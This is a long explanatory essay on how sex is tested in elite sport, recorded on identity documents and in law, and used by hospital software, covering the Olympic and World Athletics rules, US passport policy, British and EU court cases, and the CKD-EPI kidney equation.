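The Atlanta figures are still cited, though the test has ended, because they suggest that women with XY chromosomes are far more common among Olympians than elsewhere. Eight in 3,387 is 236 per 100,000, or 1 in 423. The best estimate for the general population comes from Denmark's national register of chromosome tests, which gives a rate of one XY woman in 15,625, or 6.4 per 100,000, according to *A Single-Center, Observational Study of 607 Children and Young People*. *Dilemmas of adult woman with 46,XY disorders of sexual development* (Yonathan, Wahyudi and colleagues, 2023) gives the same figure for girls born alive.

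The Olympic rate is therefore about 37 times the Danish one. At the Danish rate, a Games of that size would have had 0.2 such women, or one every four or five Games. With only eight cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is wide, about 100 to 470 per 100,000, but even its lower end is 16 times the Danish rate. Barcelona's five positives give a rate of 208 per 100,000, so Atlanta's result was not a fluke, although some women probably competed at both Games.

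Missed diagnoses may explain part of the gap, because the register counts only women whom doctors have tested, while the Olympic laboratory tested everyone. Clinics missed about six in seven men with XXY chromosomes, and they must miss some XY women too. But most XY women eventually see a doctor because their periods do not start, and Danish doctors would have had to miss 36 of every 37 XY women to explain the whole gap. Denmark may also not be representative of the countries that send teams to the Olympics, since some inherited conditions are more common in some populations than in others.

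Something about these women's bodies probably also helped them reach the Games, though not necessarily testosterone. Women with complete androgen insensitivity cannot use testosterone, but Rogol and Pieper think they are probably taller than the average XX woman because of height genes on the Y chromosome, and may have more lean tissue. Women with partial insensitivity may get some benefit from testosterone. The Atlanta breakdown combines partial and complete cases, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

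The figures cover which athletes reached elite competition, not how well they performed, so they do not show how large any advantage was or that it was unfair. Elite sport selects for many rare traits. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta won several Olympic gold medals with an inherited variant that raised his haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, to as much as 65 per cent above the male average. Rogol and Pieper would not have disqualified him. Defenders of sex testing can answer that women's events exist to protect women from one particular advantage, while no category exists to protect people with ordinary haemoglobin.

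### Testosterone limits

After 1999, officials could still investigate athletes they found suspicious. In 2009 the South African runner Caster Semenya, aged 18, won the 800 metres at the World Championships in Berlin in 1 minute 55.45 seconds, almost two and a half seconds ahead of the next runner. Rivals, officials and journalists questioned her sex, and World Athletics took until July 2010 to clear her. It then began to regulate testosterone, which it measured in nanomoles per litre of blood (nmol/L).

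| In force from | Limit | Women covered | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | 10 nmol/L | Those with unusually high natural testosterone, in all events | The Court of Arbitration for Sport suspended it in July 2015 |
| November 2018 | 5 nmol/L | Those with XY chromosomes whose bodies respond to testosterone, from 400 metres to the mile | World Athletics replaced it in 2023 |
| 2023 | 2.5 nmol/L | The same group, in all events | World Athletics replaced it with a gene test in September 2025 |

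The first testosterone limit was the bottom of the normal range for young men. World Athletics tested women only on suspicion, and its 2011 regulations included a score sheet for body hair, so whether a woman's blood was tested still depended on her appearance.

The Indian sprinter Dutee Chand challenged the testosterone rule after it kept her out of the 2014 Commonwealth Games. The Court of Arbitration for Sport found too little evidence of how much high natural testosterone improved women's performance. It suspended the rule and gave World Athletics two years to find more evidence, but said the rule's underlying assumption might well prove valid.

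World Athletics relied on a 2017 study by Bermon and Garnier, two of its own researchers, which linked high androgen levels to better results in the 400 metres, the 400-metre hurdles and the 800 metres. Bermon and Garnier published a correction in 2021, as Jensen, Schorer and Faber (2022) note in *How is the Topic of Intersex Athletes in Elite Sports Positioned*. The 2018 rule did not match even the uncorrected results. Ospina-Betancurt and colleagues point out that the rule covered the 1,500 metres and the mile, where the study had found no advantage, and left out the hammer throw and pole vault, where the study had found one. The rule also left out Chand's events, the 100 and 200 metres.

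The testosterone rule covered Caster Semenya's event, the 800 metres, and she could continue to run it only by taking medication to lower her testosterone. In 2019 the Court of Arbitration for Sport rejected her challenge. It accepted that the rule discriminated, but considered the discrimination necessary and proportionate to protect women's athletics. Switzerland's highest court upheld the decision, and Semenya took Switzerland to the European Court of Human Rights. In July 2025 that court's Grand Chamber held that the Swiss judges had denied her a fair hearing by not examining her case rigorously enough. It did not decide whether the testosterone rule violated her rights.

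Camporesi and colleagues call this a partial victory, since it allowed Semenya to return to the Swiss court. But the 2018 rule no longer existed, and within weeks World Athletics announced that it would abandon testosterone limits too. The researchers suggest, without direct evidence, that it did so to avoid a judgment on the limits. Semenya has retired, so a woman who is still competing will have to challenge the new rule.

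Unlike a gene test, a hormone limit allowed a woman who exceeded it to take medication and return to competition. But Rogol and Pieper describe a report on four athletes from developing countries with 5-alpha-reductase deficiency who had their gonads removed so that they could compete. The limit also changed, so an 800-metre runner with XY chromosomes and a constant testosterone level of 4 nmol/L was eligible in 2022 but not a year later.

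### The return of SRY

On 30 July 2025 World Athletics announced that every woman competing at its World Championships in Tokyo, which opened on 13 September, would need an SRY test. The rule took effect on 1 September and covers all competitions that count towards its world rankings, including some for under-18s. The short notice caused problems. Canada tested its athletes at the national championships with kits that did not meet the requirements, and French athletes had to take the test abroad because their country's bioethics law prohibited it.

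The IOC adopted its own sex-testing rule on 26 March 2026, after a dispute at the 2024 Paris Games over the boxers Imane Khelif and Lin Yu-ting. An international boxing federation had excluded both from its world championships over a sex test whose details it did not specify, but the IOC let them compete in Paris, and both won gold. Many people expected the change because President Trump had demanded sex testing at the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles, where the rule will first apply. The IOC attributes the change to a review of the science.

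Other sports bodies then adopted gene tests. The Women's Tennis Association (WTA) required a one-time test of all players on its tour from 21 July 2026, according to IANS's *WTA mandates one-time genetic sex testing for women's tour eligibility* (2026). WGAU's *WTA introduces gene testing for all players on women's tennis tour* (2026) links the test to eligibility for the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. In September 2026 the UCI, cycling's federation, adopted a gene test only for events that the IOC organises, according to La Télé's *Tests de genre aux JO 2028* (2026).

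Under the IOC's *Policy on the Protection of the Female (Women's) Category in Olympic Sport* (2026), an athlete gives a cheek swab, saliva or blood sample to be tested for the SRY gene. If the laboratory does not find it, she is eligible for life unless someone has reason to doubt the result. If it does, she cannot enter women's events, but she may ask for further genetic and hormonal tests. She becomes eligible if these show complete androgen insensitivity or another rare condition that prevents her body from benefiting from testosterone. The IOC expects fewer than 1 per cent of athletes to test positive. It will make the test compulsory at the Youth Olympics from 2030.

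Martínez-Patiño would test positive under this rule and then qualify for the exception, as would the Atlanta women with complete androgen insensitivity. Those with partial insensitivity would probably be ineligible, although the IOC let them compete in 1996. The woman without gonads would have to show that testosterone had given her no lasting benefit.

The IOC limits women's events to "biological females", but its exception admits a few people whom its own wording treats as male, because it describes the XY conditions, including complete androgen insensitivity, as affecting "biological males". World Athletics makes the same exception and defines anyone with a Y chromosome as male. Both exceptions fit the rules' actual aim, which is to exclude people who have benefited from testosterone, but the definitions are based on the gene.

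### The case for the test

The main reason for sex testing is the male advantage in performance. Among elite athletes, the IOC puts it at 10 to 12 per cent in most running and swimming events, and at 20 per cent or more in most throws and jumps. In events that depend on explosive power, such as punching and lifting, it can exceed 100 per cent. The International Hockey Federation's *International Olympic Committee announces new policy* quotes the IOC's president, Kirsty Coventry, as arguing that at the Games "even the smallest margins can be the difference between victory and defeat". Healthy men have 15 to 20 times as much testosterone as healthy women, and the ranges do not overlap. From puberty, testosterone gives men larger muscles, bones, hearts and lungs and more red blood cells. The IOC sees no evidence that lowering testosterone later removes the advantage, partly because some of these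 traits are permanent.

These percentages are good evidence for having women's events. They are less direct evidence about the people the rule excludes, because they compare men with women rather than XY women with other women. The IOC reasons that most athletes with an XY condition have testes, male levels of testosterone and tissues that respond to it, and so share the cause of men's advantage. This is a sound reason to expect some benefit, but it does not show that each of them has the full 10 per cent. In partial androgen insensitivity, the response to testosterone varies from person to person.

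The IOC also cites safety in contact sports, where a stronger opponent can do more damage. It extends the rule to every sport, though a federation can seek an exemption for events where strength, power and endurance do not matter.

The test is also attractive because it is simple. A cheek swab is far less intrusive than the inspections of 1966. Unlike testosterone levels, SRY does not change from day to day or with medication, so one test can be enough for life. An athlete can take it early, before she spends years training for an event she cannot enter.

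Someone has to decide who enters a women's event, even if a lawyer might call all this disproportionate. In a reader comment on Verfassungsblog's *The IOC's Great Leap Backwards on Genetic Sex Testing* (2026), William Brennan argued that anyone who supports women's sport must accept some way of sorting people by sex, and that critics who reject the SRY test without offering a workable alternative are in effect opposing women's sport. The argument has force, but Rogol and Pieper do offer an alternative, which is to admit anyone who was born and raised through puberty as female and still regards herself as female. Their rule would have included Semenya and Martínez-Patiño, but it would not satisfy people who object to any competitor with a male-type puberty.

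### What the gene cannot show

Andrew Sinclair, who discovered the SRY gene, objects that the test shows only whether the gene is present, not whether it works, whether testes formed, whether they make testosterone or whether the body can use it. A woman with complete gonadal dysgenesis can test positive although she has no working testes. Supporters reply that the swab is only a first screen, and that athletes who test positive can choose to have further tests.

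How fair the testing is depends on its second stage, in which an athlete who tests positive must satisfy the World Athletics medical manager that she has complete androgen insensitivity. Camporesi and colleagues object that the rules set no standard of proof, no list of acceptable evidence and no deadline, while the athlete stays out of competition. The biology can also be uncertain, since doctors find a fault in the androgen receptor gene in only a minority of suspected new cases of partial insensitivity. They also point to an earlier case, in which the Court of Arbitration for Sport held that World Athletics could not make the runner Blake Leeper prove that his artificial legs gave him no advantage. The two situations are closely parallel, but it is unclear whether a court would extend that ruling to a gene.

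A negative SRY test can also be misleading. The IOC rule would make people who have testes but no SRY eligible for life, though most of them live as men and few would try to enter a women's event. An XX woman with congenital adrenal hyperplasia would also pass, however much androgen her adrenal glands had made. The rule does not treat all unusual androgen exposure alike, and it could not do so without bringing back hormone tests.

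Critics dispute the IOC's claim of scientific consensus. In the Verfassungsblog article, the legal scholars Michele Krech and Antoine Duval object that the IOC has published neither the names of its expert group nor its findings. OII Europe's *Statement on new IOC guidelines March 2026* (2026), from a network of intersex organisations, makes a similar complaint. The IOC says it needed confidentiality to get candid advice. It also says that interviews and an online survey with more than 1,100 responses showed broad support among female athletes, but outsiders cannot tell how broad without the questions or results. Brennan replied that, as he recalled, the panel behind the IOC's more permissive 2021 framework had been just as secretive.

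Medical bodies are mostly wary of sex testing in sport. The European Society of Human Genetics warned in 2025 that the test cannot completely determine whether someone should compete as a woman, but did not condemn it. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, the professional body for US medical geneticists, opposed sex testing in sport in 2026. It was the latest of several medical organisations to oppose hormone, chromosome and gene tests for athletes, according to *Medical consensus builds against “sex testing” in sports* (2026) by interACT, which campaigns against such tests. "Consensus" is too strong a word, because the IOC's own doctors disagree. Still, geneticists would have to interpret a positive result, so their opposition is a practical problem for the rule.

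### Consent and the law

World Athletics relies on athletes' consent to process their genetic data. Camporesi and colleagues argue that this consent is not free, because a woman who refuses loses her career, and not informed, because the rules provide for counselling only after a positive result. The IOC recommends giving athletes information beforehand and counselling at each step of any further evaluation, but leaves the details to federations. Krech and Duval expect courts to ask whether the gain in fairness justifies the harm to the women excluded. The IOC notes that no supranational court has ruled against defining the women's category by biological sex. Krech and Duval reply that nobody has yet brought the question before such a court.

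A French minister came out against genetic tests for female athletes in November 2026, according to *Ministra da França é contra testes genéticos em atletas do sexo feminino* (Silva, 2026). The IOC had said in March that athletes from France and Norway, which prohibit the test, could lawfully take it in another country, and that no country bars its citizens from doing so. This may keep the athletes within the law, but they must travel abroad to prove they are eligible for women's events, and it does not resolve a government's objection to the test itself.

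### Washington's Initiative 638

The IOC says that its policy does not apply to grassroots sport. Schools in the United States now accept more than one kind of test, unlike the Olympics. In November 2026 voters in Washington State approved Initiative 638, which bans transgender girls from girls' school sports and reverses the state's longstanding rules. The ban was due to take effect on 3 December (Santos, 2026, *Washington voters approve ban on trans girls in girls' K-12 sports*). Colorado's voters passed a ban in the same election (Graves, 2026, *WA voters pass trans athlete ban in school sports*).

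Any girl who wants to play on a girls' team in Washington must provide medical proof of her sex, through a genital examination, a hormone test or a chromosome test, according to OPB's *Washington voters pass initiative to ban transgender girls in girls’ sports* (2026). Boys need no proof. Sports bodies tried all three methods between 1966 and 2025 and abandoned each one. The methods can give different results for the same girl, so her eligibility could depend on which test her doctor chose. A girl with complete androgen insensitivity would pass the genital examination, but she has XY chromosomes and testosterone in the male range. A girl with classic congenital adrenal hyperplasia has XX chromosomes but might fail the genital examination.

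Opponents of Washington's I-638 were already bringing legal challenges by mid-November, according to *Washingtonians React with Anger to Draconian Trans Sports Ban* (2026), published by Assigned Media, a news site that opposes the measure. Medical organisations in the state supported pausing its implementation because of concerns about medically unnecessary examinations, patients' privacy, ethics and access to care (Short, *Washington Medical Organizations Support Pause on Implementation of I-638*, 2026). On 4 December, ABC News' *A transgender athlete ban requires girls to show medical proof* (2026) reported that some doctors thought proving a girl's sex would be harder than it sounds.

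## The male-or-female field in state records and identity documents

Most government offices determine a person's sex by copying a letter, M or F, from an earlier document, without examining the person. The first document in the chain is usually the birth register. The letter has effects because rules in laws, pay scales and computer programs depend on it.

In 1958 a British registrar amended the birth entry of Jonathan Ferguson, a technical writer at the Ministry of Supply, from female to male. According to Hicks (2019), in *Hacking the Cis-tem*, Ferguson kept doing the same work but was moved to a different job category with a man's salary. At about the same time, the Admiralty advised a transgender woman it employed to put off official recognition until at least January 1960 and to wear men's clothes in the meantime. The civil service was phasing in equal pay, so an earlier change would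 have cost her money.

### Britain's national insurance computers

Britain's post-war national insurance scheme collected contributions from workers and paid them pensions and sickness benefits. Administrators needed to know each person's sex because the rules differed for men and women. The scheme's planners assumed that most women would depend on a husband, so women paid in less and received less. Women also reached pension age at 60, five years before men.

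Each worker had a card showing their name and sex, and employers could not lawfully hire anyone without seeing it. A transgender man with a card that listed him as female therefore had to reveal his history to every employer. From 1954 transgender people wrote to the Ministry of Pensions asking for corrected cards, and by the 1970s hundreds had done so.

Officials treated each change as the correction of a registrar's mistake, because they did not accept that anyone could change sex. An applicant needed two witnesses, usually including a doctor, to swear that the original birth entry was an error. Once the registrar had amended the certificate, the ministry could change the card. Officials followed the same procedure for the Admiralty employee, although she had fathered two children. The ministry gave weight to steady employment and favoured professionals over other workers. It also kept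 handwritten lists of applicants and shared them with government doctors, who wanted them for research.

In 1962 the ministry introduced the EMIDEC 2400, a mainframe computer that handled more than 32 million accounts. As computers took over more of the work, officials became less accommodating. From April 1975 contributions depended on earnings, at mostly equal rates for men and women, and employers needed only a worker's name and number. The department then stopped changing cards, saying that nobody had to show one any more. An internal memo of June 1975 gave another reason, that a card in a new name "might encourage him to believe that the department accepts his 'change of sex'" and that he could claim a woman's benefits. Hicks points out that the two reasons conflict, because a card that no longer mattered would be of little use to its holder.

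According to a 1980 memo, the account of each known transgender person carried an indicator that sent every query to a special section. The computer's compatibility check was designed to fail for these accounts, and staff resolved each case by hand. They had written instructions for "run of the mill" cases, so programmers could probably have automated those. Hicks infers that officials wanted to make it harder for transgender people to get their benefits.

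No one gives this as the aim in the memos that Hicks quotes, and confidentiality is another plausible motive, since the ministry already barred junior staff from these files. Such restrictions protected Christine Goodwin's privacy but also gave her worse service than other people got. Goodwin, a transgender woman, later told the European Court of Human Rights that the department had marked her file as sensitive, so only staff of a certain grade could open it and she had to make special appointments for trivial matters.

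The episode only partly supports the idea that software repeats classifications officials have already made. The software applied an old rule, that the birth record decides, but clerks working on paper had found a way round it. Officials ended that workaround as they computerised, and used the new system to justify doing so.

### Evidence rules for US passports

The sex field on a US passport, which the State Department added in 1976, is supposed to help officials confirm the bearer's identity. According to a federal court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), even before 1976 the department let people change the name on a passport to reflect a change of sex if they sent certain evidence. Since 1992, the department has had four rules about when the sex listed could differ from the one recorded at birth.

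| Period | What an applicant needed |
|---|---|
| 1992 to 2010 | Evidence of surgical reassignment |
| 2010 to 2021 | A doctor's certificate of clinical treatment for gender transition |
| 2021 to January 2025 | The applicant's own statement |
| From January 2025 | No evidence was enough, except under a court order in force for part of 2025 |

*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion to Stay Agency Action* (Kobick, 2025), the judge's order in the main passport case, describes the first two passport rules. The second, in the State Department's *7 FAM 1300 Appendix M* (2010), did not require an amended birth certificate, because states and countries differ on whether they will issue one. The third let applicants choose M or F regardless of their other documents, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS recalls Foreign Affairs Manual section allowing self-certification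 of gender*.

The department also introduced a third passport marker, X. Dana Zzyym, an intersex applicant who would tick neither M nor F, had sued after the department refused to issue a passport. In 2020 an appeals court told the department to reconsider, and in June 2021 the department announced the X marker. The 19th's *U.S. to add X gender marker on passports* (2021) quotes Zzyym, who hoped to have "an accurate passport" soon. Applicants in general could choose X from 11 April 2022.

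In the international standard for passports, X means "unspecified", so it does not have to mean a third sex. It can cover people whose sex is hard to classify, people who identify as neither a man nor a woman, and people who prefer not to say. NPR's *Trump's passport policy leaves trans, intersex Americans in the lurch* (2025) reported that thousands of X passports were thought to be in circulation.

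### Sex at conception and sex on paper

President Trump signed Executive Order 14168 on 20 January 2025. Its text, *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth* (Federal Register, 2025), recognises two unchangeable sexes. It defines a female as someone who belongs "at conception" to the sex that makes the large reproductive cell, and a male as someone who belongs at conception to the sex that makes the small one. It requires passports, visas and other federal identity documents to match these definitions.

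NASPAG's *The Biological Reality of Sex and Intersex*, a statement by specialists in children's hormones, objects that the gonads of all embryos are alike early in pregnancy. A defender of the order can reply that an embryo only has to belong to the sex that makes the reproductive cells, not make them itself. But the order does not explain what makes an embryo belong to one sex or the other.

*Defining Sex* (2025), guidance from the federal health department (HHS), defines a female as someone whose reproductive system has the function of producing eggs at maturity, "absent disruption or congenital anomaly", and a male as someone whose system has the function of producing sperm. It adds that genes determine sex at conception. This is close to the gametic definition, and the guidance cites Geoff Parker's work on gamete size. But it also says that every individual is either female or male, which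 Parker and his co-authors say does not follow from the definition.

Officials who issue documents check other documents rather than apply either definition directly. The State Department's *Guidance to Visa-Issuing Posts on January 20 Executive Order 14168* (2025) quotes the words about reproductive cells, then tells consular officers to accept the sex on a foreign passport unless they have reason to doubt it. If documents conflict, the officer examines them, interviews the applicant and may ask for a birth certificate. USCIS (2025), the immigration agency, treats a person's sex as what the birth certificate issued at or near birth generally shows.

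Passport staff similarly consult birth certificates, identity cards and earlier passports, according to a memo described in NBC News' *Passports with 'X' sex markers will be valid until they expire*. Under the memo, they rely on the document issued closest to birth if an applicant asks to change the sex marker. If the records conflict, or show only X or "intersex", staff must suspend the application until the applicant supplies more evidence. The standard is a "preponderance of evidence", meaning more likely than not, according to Truthout's *Leaked Memo Details How Intrusive Anti-Trans Passport Policy Will Be Implemented*.

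Passport officials therefore apply the order's definition through two proxies, using sex at birth in place of sex at conception and an early document in place of sex at birth. This is practical because the early record is right by the gametic definition for nearly everyone, and few people would want consular officers to test chromosomes. But where the record and the definition disagree, officials usually follow the record. The last column of this table is an inference from the published rules, not a list of decided cases.

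| Person | Sex under the order, as HHS explains it | Earliest record | Likely passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with complete androgen insensitivity | male | F | F |
| Man with 5-alpha-reductase deficiency, raised as a girl | male | F | F, unless officials accept that the record was wrong |
| Woman with XX chromosomes and classic CAH, registered as a boy and re-registered years later | female | M | M, unless officials accept that the record was wrong |
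| Woman with complete gonadal dysgenesis | unclear | F | F |

On the most natural reading of the guidance, the woman with complete androgen insensitivity is a male whose lack of sperm is a "congenital anomaly", so interACT is right that the order would define her by her gonads. She would probably still get a passport marked F, because a midwife recorded a girl and no later document contradicts that. She is protected as long as nobody compares her passport with her medical file.

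The man and woman in the next two rows fare worse. Both live as the sex that the order assigns them, but the passport rule may give each of them the letter for the opposite sex. Jennifer Sensiba, an intersex woman in New Mexico, told NPR about a related problem. Her birth certificate lists her as male and her driving licence lists her as female, and she expected officials to follow the birth certificate.

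### *Orr v. Trump*

In February 2025 seven people sued over the passport rule in *Orr v. Trump*. They argued that it discriminated on the basis of sex, arose from hostility to transgender people, and reversed 33 years of practice without a proper explanation. Judge Kobick blocked the rule for six of them in April and for a much larger group in June.

On 6 November 2025, in *Trump v. Orr* (2025), the US Supreme Court let the government enforce the rule while the case continued. In a brief unsigned order, the majority compared sex at birth with country of birth, reasoning that in both cases the government is "merely attesting to a historical fact" and treats nobody differently. The majority found the government likely to win.

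Justice Jackson, joined by two colleagues, replied that a passport exists to identify its bearer. The government had shown no confusion caused by passports that matched people's gender identity, whereas several plaintiffs described searches or accusations of carrying false documents when theirs did not match. She also questioned the rule's urgency, since it left existing passports valid until they expired.

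The comparison with birthplace works if the field is there to record a fact about the past. It works much less well if the field is there to help border officers recognise travellers, because officers don't expect a person's face to show where they were born. The majority did not explain which purpose the field serves. The comparison also assumes that the government knows the fact it is recording, but the early records of some intersex people are wrong.

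The order was provisional, and the case has since gone back to the trial court. In June 2026 both sides asked the appeals court to cancel the injunction. The plaintiffs did so because they wanted their stalled case to resume. The First Circuit's *Judgment* (2026) cancelled the injunction without ruling on whether the policy is lawful. The two sides will be exchanging evidence until at least spring 2027, according to the ACLU's *Orr v. Trump*, which the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in September 2026.

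The State Department's *Sex Markers in Passports* says the department issues passports only with an M or F marker matching the applicant's sex at birth, and will ask for more records if a birth certificate does not show a sex. Human Rights Campaign, which opposes the policy, reports in its guide *Passports & Travel* (2026) that people who have lived for years with updated documents are receiving letters asking for their original records.

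### *For Women Scotland*

The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Christine Goodwin in 2002, and the UK Parliament responded with the Gender Recognition Act 2004. A transgender person who meets its conditions receives a certificate that changes their legal sex for most purposes, along with a new birth certificate. The Equality Act 2010 bans sex discrimination but allows some single-sex services. The Act did not specify whether "woman" included a transgender woman who held a recognition certificate.

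A Scottish law of 2018 set a target for women to make up half the non-executive members of public boards. The Scottish government's guidance counted transgender women with gender recognition certificates as women, and the campaign group For Women Scotland challenged it in court. On 16 April 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, which the judges defined as a person's sex at birth.

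The judges reasoned from the rest of the Act. Its rules on pregnancy protect women, so they would not cover a pregnant transgender man if his certificate made him a man under the Act. Its definition of sexual orientation would also change, because "lesbian" would include people who were male at birth and are attracted to women. Certificates are also confidential, so a rule based on them would divide transgender people into those with and without one, and a shop or a refuge could not tell the two groups apart. The judges added that transgender people are still separately protected against discrimination for gender reassignment.

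The confidentiality argument also raises a problem for the judges' own reading. In Britain, someone with a recognition certificate has a birth certificate showing the new sex, so the document that US officials treat as decisive may not reveal sex at birth. A women's refuge that wants to apply the ruling may have to rely on what people tell it or on how they look. The court was interpreting a statute and did not say how sex should be proved.

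It did not say how to classify people with intersex traits either. An English judge had faced that problem in *W v W* (2001), a case about whether a marriage was valid. The wife had partial androgen insensitivity, and her parents had registered her as a boy. The judge considered her chromosomes, gonads, genitals, hormones, secondary sexual characteristics and psychology together, and held that she was a woman for the purposes of marriage. He was in effect using a multivariate definition, which classified her as a woman even though her chromosomes and birth record were both male.

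### Accuracy and necessity under EU data law

European Union judges have applied data protection law to the sex field. That law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to collect no more than they need. In 2014 Hungary granted asylum to an Iranian because he was a transgender man, but recorded him as female in the asylum register. When he asked for a correction in 2022, the authority refused because he had not proved he had undergone surgery.

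In *Deldits*, decided in March 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the accuracy of data depends on the purpose for which an authority collected them. If the register's purpose was to identify the refugee, the field would seem to refer to the gender he lived in, not the sex recorded at his birth. Hungary could ask for reasonable evidence but could not require surgery, and it could not refuse to correct the entry on the ground that it had no procedure for legally recognising a change of gender.

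The US majority asked whether the government may display a fact, but the EU judges first asked what the field was for. By the EU judges' reasoning, the same letter can be accurate in one register and inaccurate in another. Their question is a better starting point when people disagree about what the word "sex" on a form means. It does not guarantee transgender people a new letter everywhere, because an authority that showed a real need to record sex at birth, for example for medical screening, would have a stronger case for keeping the old entry.

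*Mousse*, decided by the EU court in January 2025, concerned the French railway's online ticket seller, which made every customer choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an association that campaigns against discrimination, had complained to the French data protection authority, which found nothing wrong. The court held that a company may rely on the contract to require a title only if it cannot perform the contract without one. A train ticket does not depend on a title, and the company could greet customers with a neutral phrase instead. The company also could not rely on its interest in personalised marketing if it had not told customers about that interest, or if the practice created a risk of discrimination.

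### Recording sex, gender identity, both or neither

The case for a stable sex field is clearest in statistics. In March 2025 the sociologist Alice Sullivan published her *Review of Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender*, which the British government had commissioned. She found that some public bodies recorded sex, others recorded gender identity, and others mixed the two under a single heading. She recommended that they record biological sex by default and ask about gender identity in a separate question.

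Moving a few people between categories can distort statistics when one category is much smaller than the other. Suppose police record 1,000 male and 20 female suspects for an offence, and five of the men are then recorded as women instead. The male count falls by half a per cent, but the female count rises by a quarter. Anyone studying women who commit the offence would be badly misled, even though transgender people are a small minority of the population. The same change might make almost no difference to figures such as average income.

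Sullivan also gives safeguarding as a reason. If a child's records move to a new name, number and sex, staff may miss earlier warnings. She raised this risk particularly about patient records. People who run single-sex services argue that they need a criterion that does not depend on a user's own statement, especially in a refuge for women attacked by men. These are good reasons for some institutions to know a person's sex at birth, but they don't require the letter to appear on every document. A safeguarding team can link old and new records without showing them to a receptionist.

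Asking about sex and gender separately keeps more information than recording one letter for both, but it introduces other errors. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked for people's sex and then, in a voluntary question, whether their gender identity was the same as the sex registered at birth. About 262,000 people said it was not. The statistics office later downgraded the status of the figures because some respondents, particularly those with limited English, may have misunderstood the question. Anyone who can read both answers can also tell who is transgender, and neither answer would identify most intersex people.

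The American Medical Association wants government IDs to reflect the gender identity that people report, according to NPR. This would help an officer who only has to match a face to a card, but not a researcher who needs to know sex at birth. Germany's national identity card does not list sex, and officials identify its holder by photograph, height and eye colour. Passports are harder to change because the international standard requires a sex field, though it accepts X as an entry.

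## The sex field in hospital records and medical software

Hospital software uses the M or F in a patient's record to set the normal range for some blood tests, calculate kidney function and drug doses, and trigger screening reminders. The entry also affects which bills an insurer will pay. Laboratory systems usually require it (Irwig, 2020, *Which reference range should we use for transgender and gender diverse patients?*), although most tests have the same range for everyone.

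### What the letter controls

The letter in the sex field stands in for a different trait in almost every use. Much of the table follows *Approach to Interpreting Common Laboratory Pathology Tests in Transgender Individuals* (Cheung, Lim and colleagues, 2020), which separates tests that depend on hormones from those that depend on the size of an organ.

| What staff or software use the letter for | What it stands in for | Someone it can mislead them about |
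|---|---|---|
| Normal range for haemoglobin | Testosterone acting on the body | A person recorded as F who takes testosterone |
| Estimate of kidney function, and drug doses based on it | Muscle mass | A woman recorded as M after 20 years on oestrogen |
| Limit for troponin, a sign of heart damage | Size of the heart | A transgender man recorded as M |
| Normal range for iron stores | Menstruation or pregnancy | A transgender man who still menstruates |
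| Reminders for cervical or prostate tests | Having the organ | A woman whose cervix surgeons have removed |
| Bed on a single-sex ward | Identity or sex at birth, depending on the policy | Anyone for whom the two differ |
| Billing checks | The procedures an insurer expects for that sex | A transgender man who needs a pelvic ultrasound |

The same patient can need an F in the sex field for one test and an M for another. Cheung and colleagues describe a 49-year-old transgender man who had taken testosterone for ten years and came to an emergency department with chest pain. His troponin was 24 nanograms per litre, above the female limit of 16 but below the male limit of 26. They advised using the female limit, because nobody has shown that testosterone enlarges an adult's heart. Further tests showed that his heart was not getting enough blood. However, they would compare his haemoglobin with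 the male range, because testosterone raises it within months. The advice rests mostly on physiology, because researchers have not followed patients for long enough to compare outcomes under the two ranges.

For a person with a DSD, the recorded sex can be right for one test and misleading for another. The female range for haemoglobin should suit a woman with complete androgen insensitivity, because her body cannot use its testosterone. A laboratory would therefore choose the right range from the F recorded at her birth, and the wrong one from her chromosomes or testosterone level. The same F is misleading for cervical screening, because she has no cervix.

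In *Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity Data in Oncology* (2025), an interview study of American cancer care workers, some described temporarily changing a patient's recorded sex so that an insurer would pay for a scan or treatment. Insurers had refused pelvic ultrasounds and mammograms for transgender patients, and appeals were slow. While the change is in place, it can also alter the normal ranges for the patient's blood tests. At one cancer centre, someone ordered a pregnancy test for a transgender woman after dismissing a pop-up with the relevant information. Staff there saw so many alerts that they had stopped reading them.

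Permanently changing a patient's marker in the British health service can also involve deleting notes that refer to the sex registered at birth, and possibly diagnostic codes. *Towards Best-Practice Healthcare for Transgender Patients* (2025) describes two general practices that tried to find their transgender patients by searching for such codes. The researchers expected the search to miss people, so they also looked for hormone prescriptions. Alice Sullivan's review of British data advised against changing markers or issuing new patient numbers, according to the website StopVAW.

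### The kidney equation

The glomerular filtration rate is the rate at which the kidneys filter waste from the blood. Measuring it directly takes hours, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly, but muscular people also make more of it, so someone with large muscles and healthy kidneys can have the same level as a smaller person with damaged kidneys.

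Sex enters the calculation as a proxy for muscle. The equation that American laboratories use, from a research group called CKD-EPI, dates from 2021. In the version in NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, a guide from the US government's kidney institute, it reads:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

Scr is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The constant κ is 0.7 for females and 0.9 for males, and α is −0.241 for females and −0.302 for males. Min and max pick the smaller and larger of the two numbers in brackets, so only one of them affects the estimate for a given patient. Extra creatinine lowers the estimate slightly when creatinine is below κ and steeply when it is above κ.

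Take a 40-year-old with a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, which is above κ for either sex.

- With F in the record, 1.0 divided by 0.7 is 1.43, which becomes 0.652 when raised to the power −1.2. The age term is 0.780. The result is 142 × 0.652 × 0.780 × 1.012, or about 73.
- With M, 1.0 divided by 0.9 is 1.11, which becomes 0.881. The result is 142 × 0.881 × 0.780, or about 98.

The estimates are in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. When creatinine is above 0.9, the M estimate is 34 per cent higher than the F estimate for the same blood sample. Stage 3 kidney disease begins below 60, so a patient whose estimate is between 60 and 80 as M would be below 60 as F.

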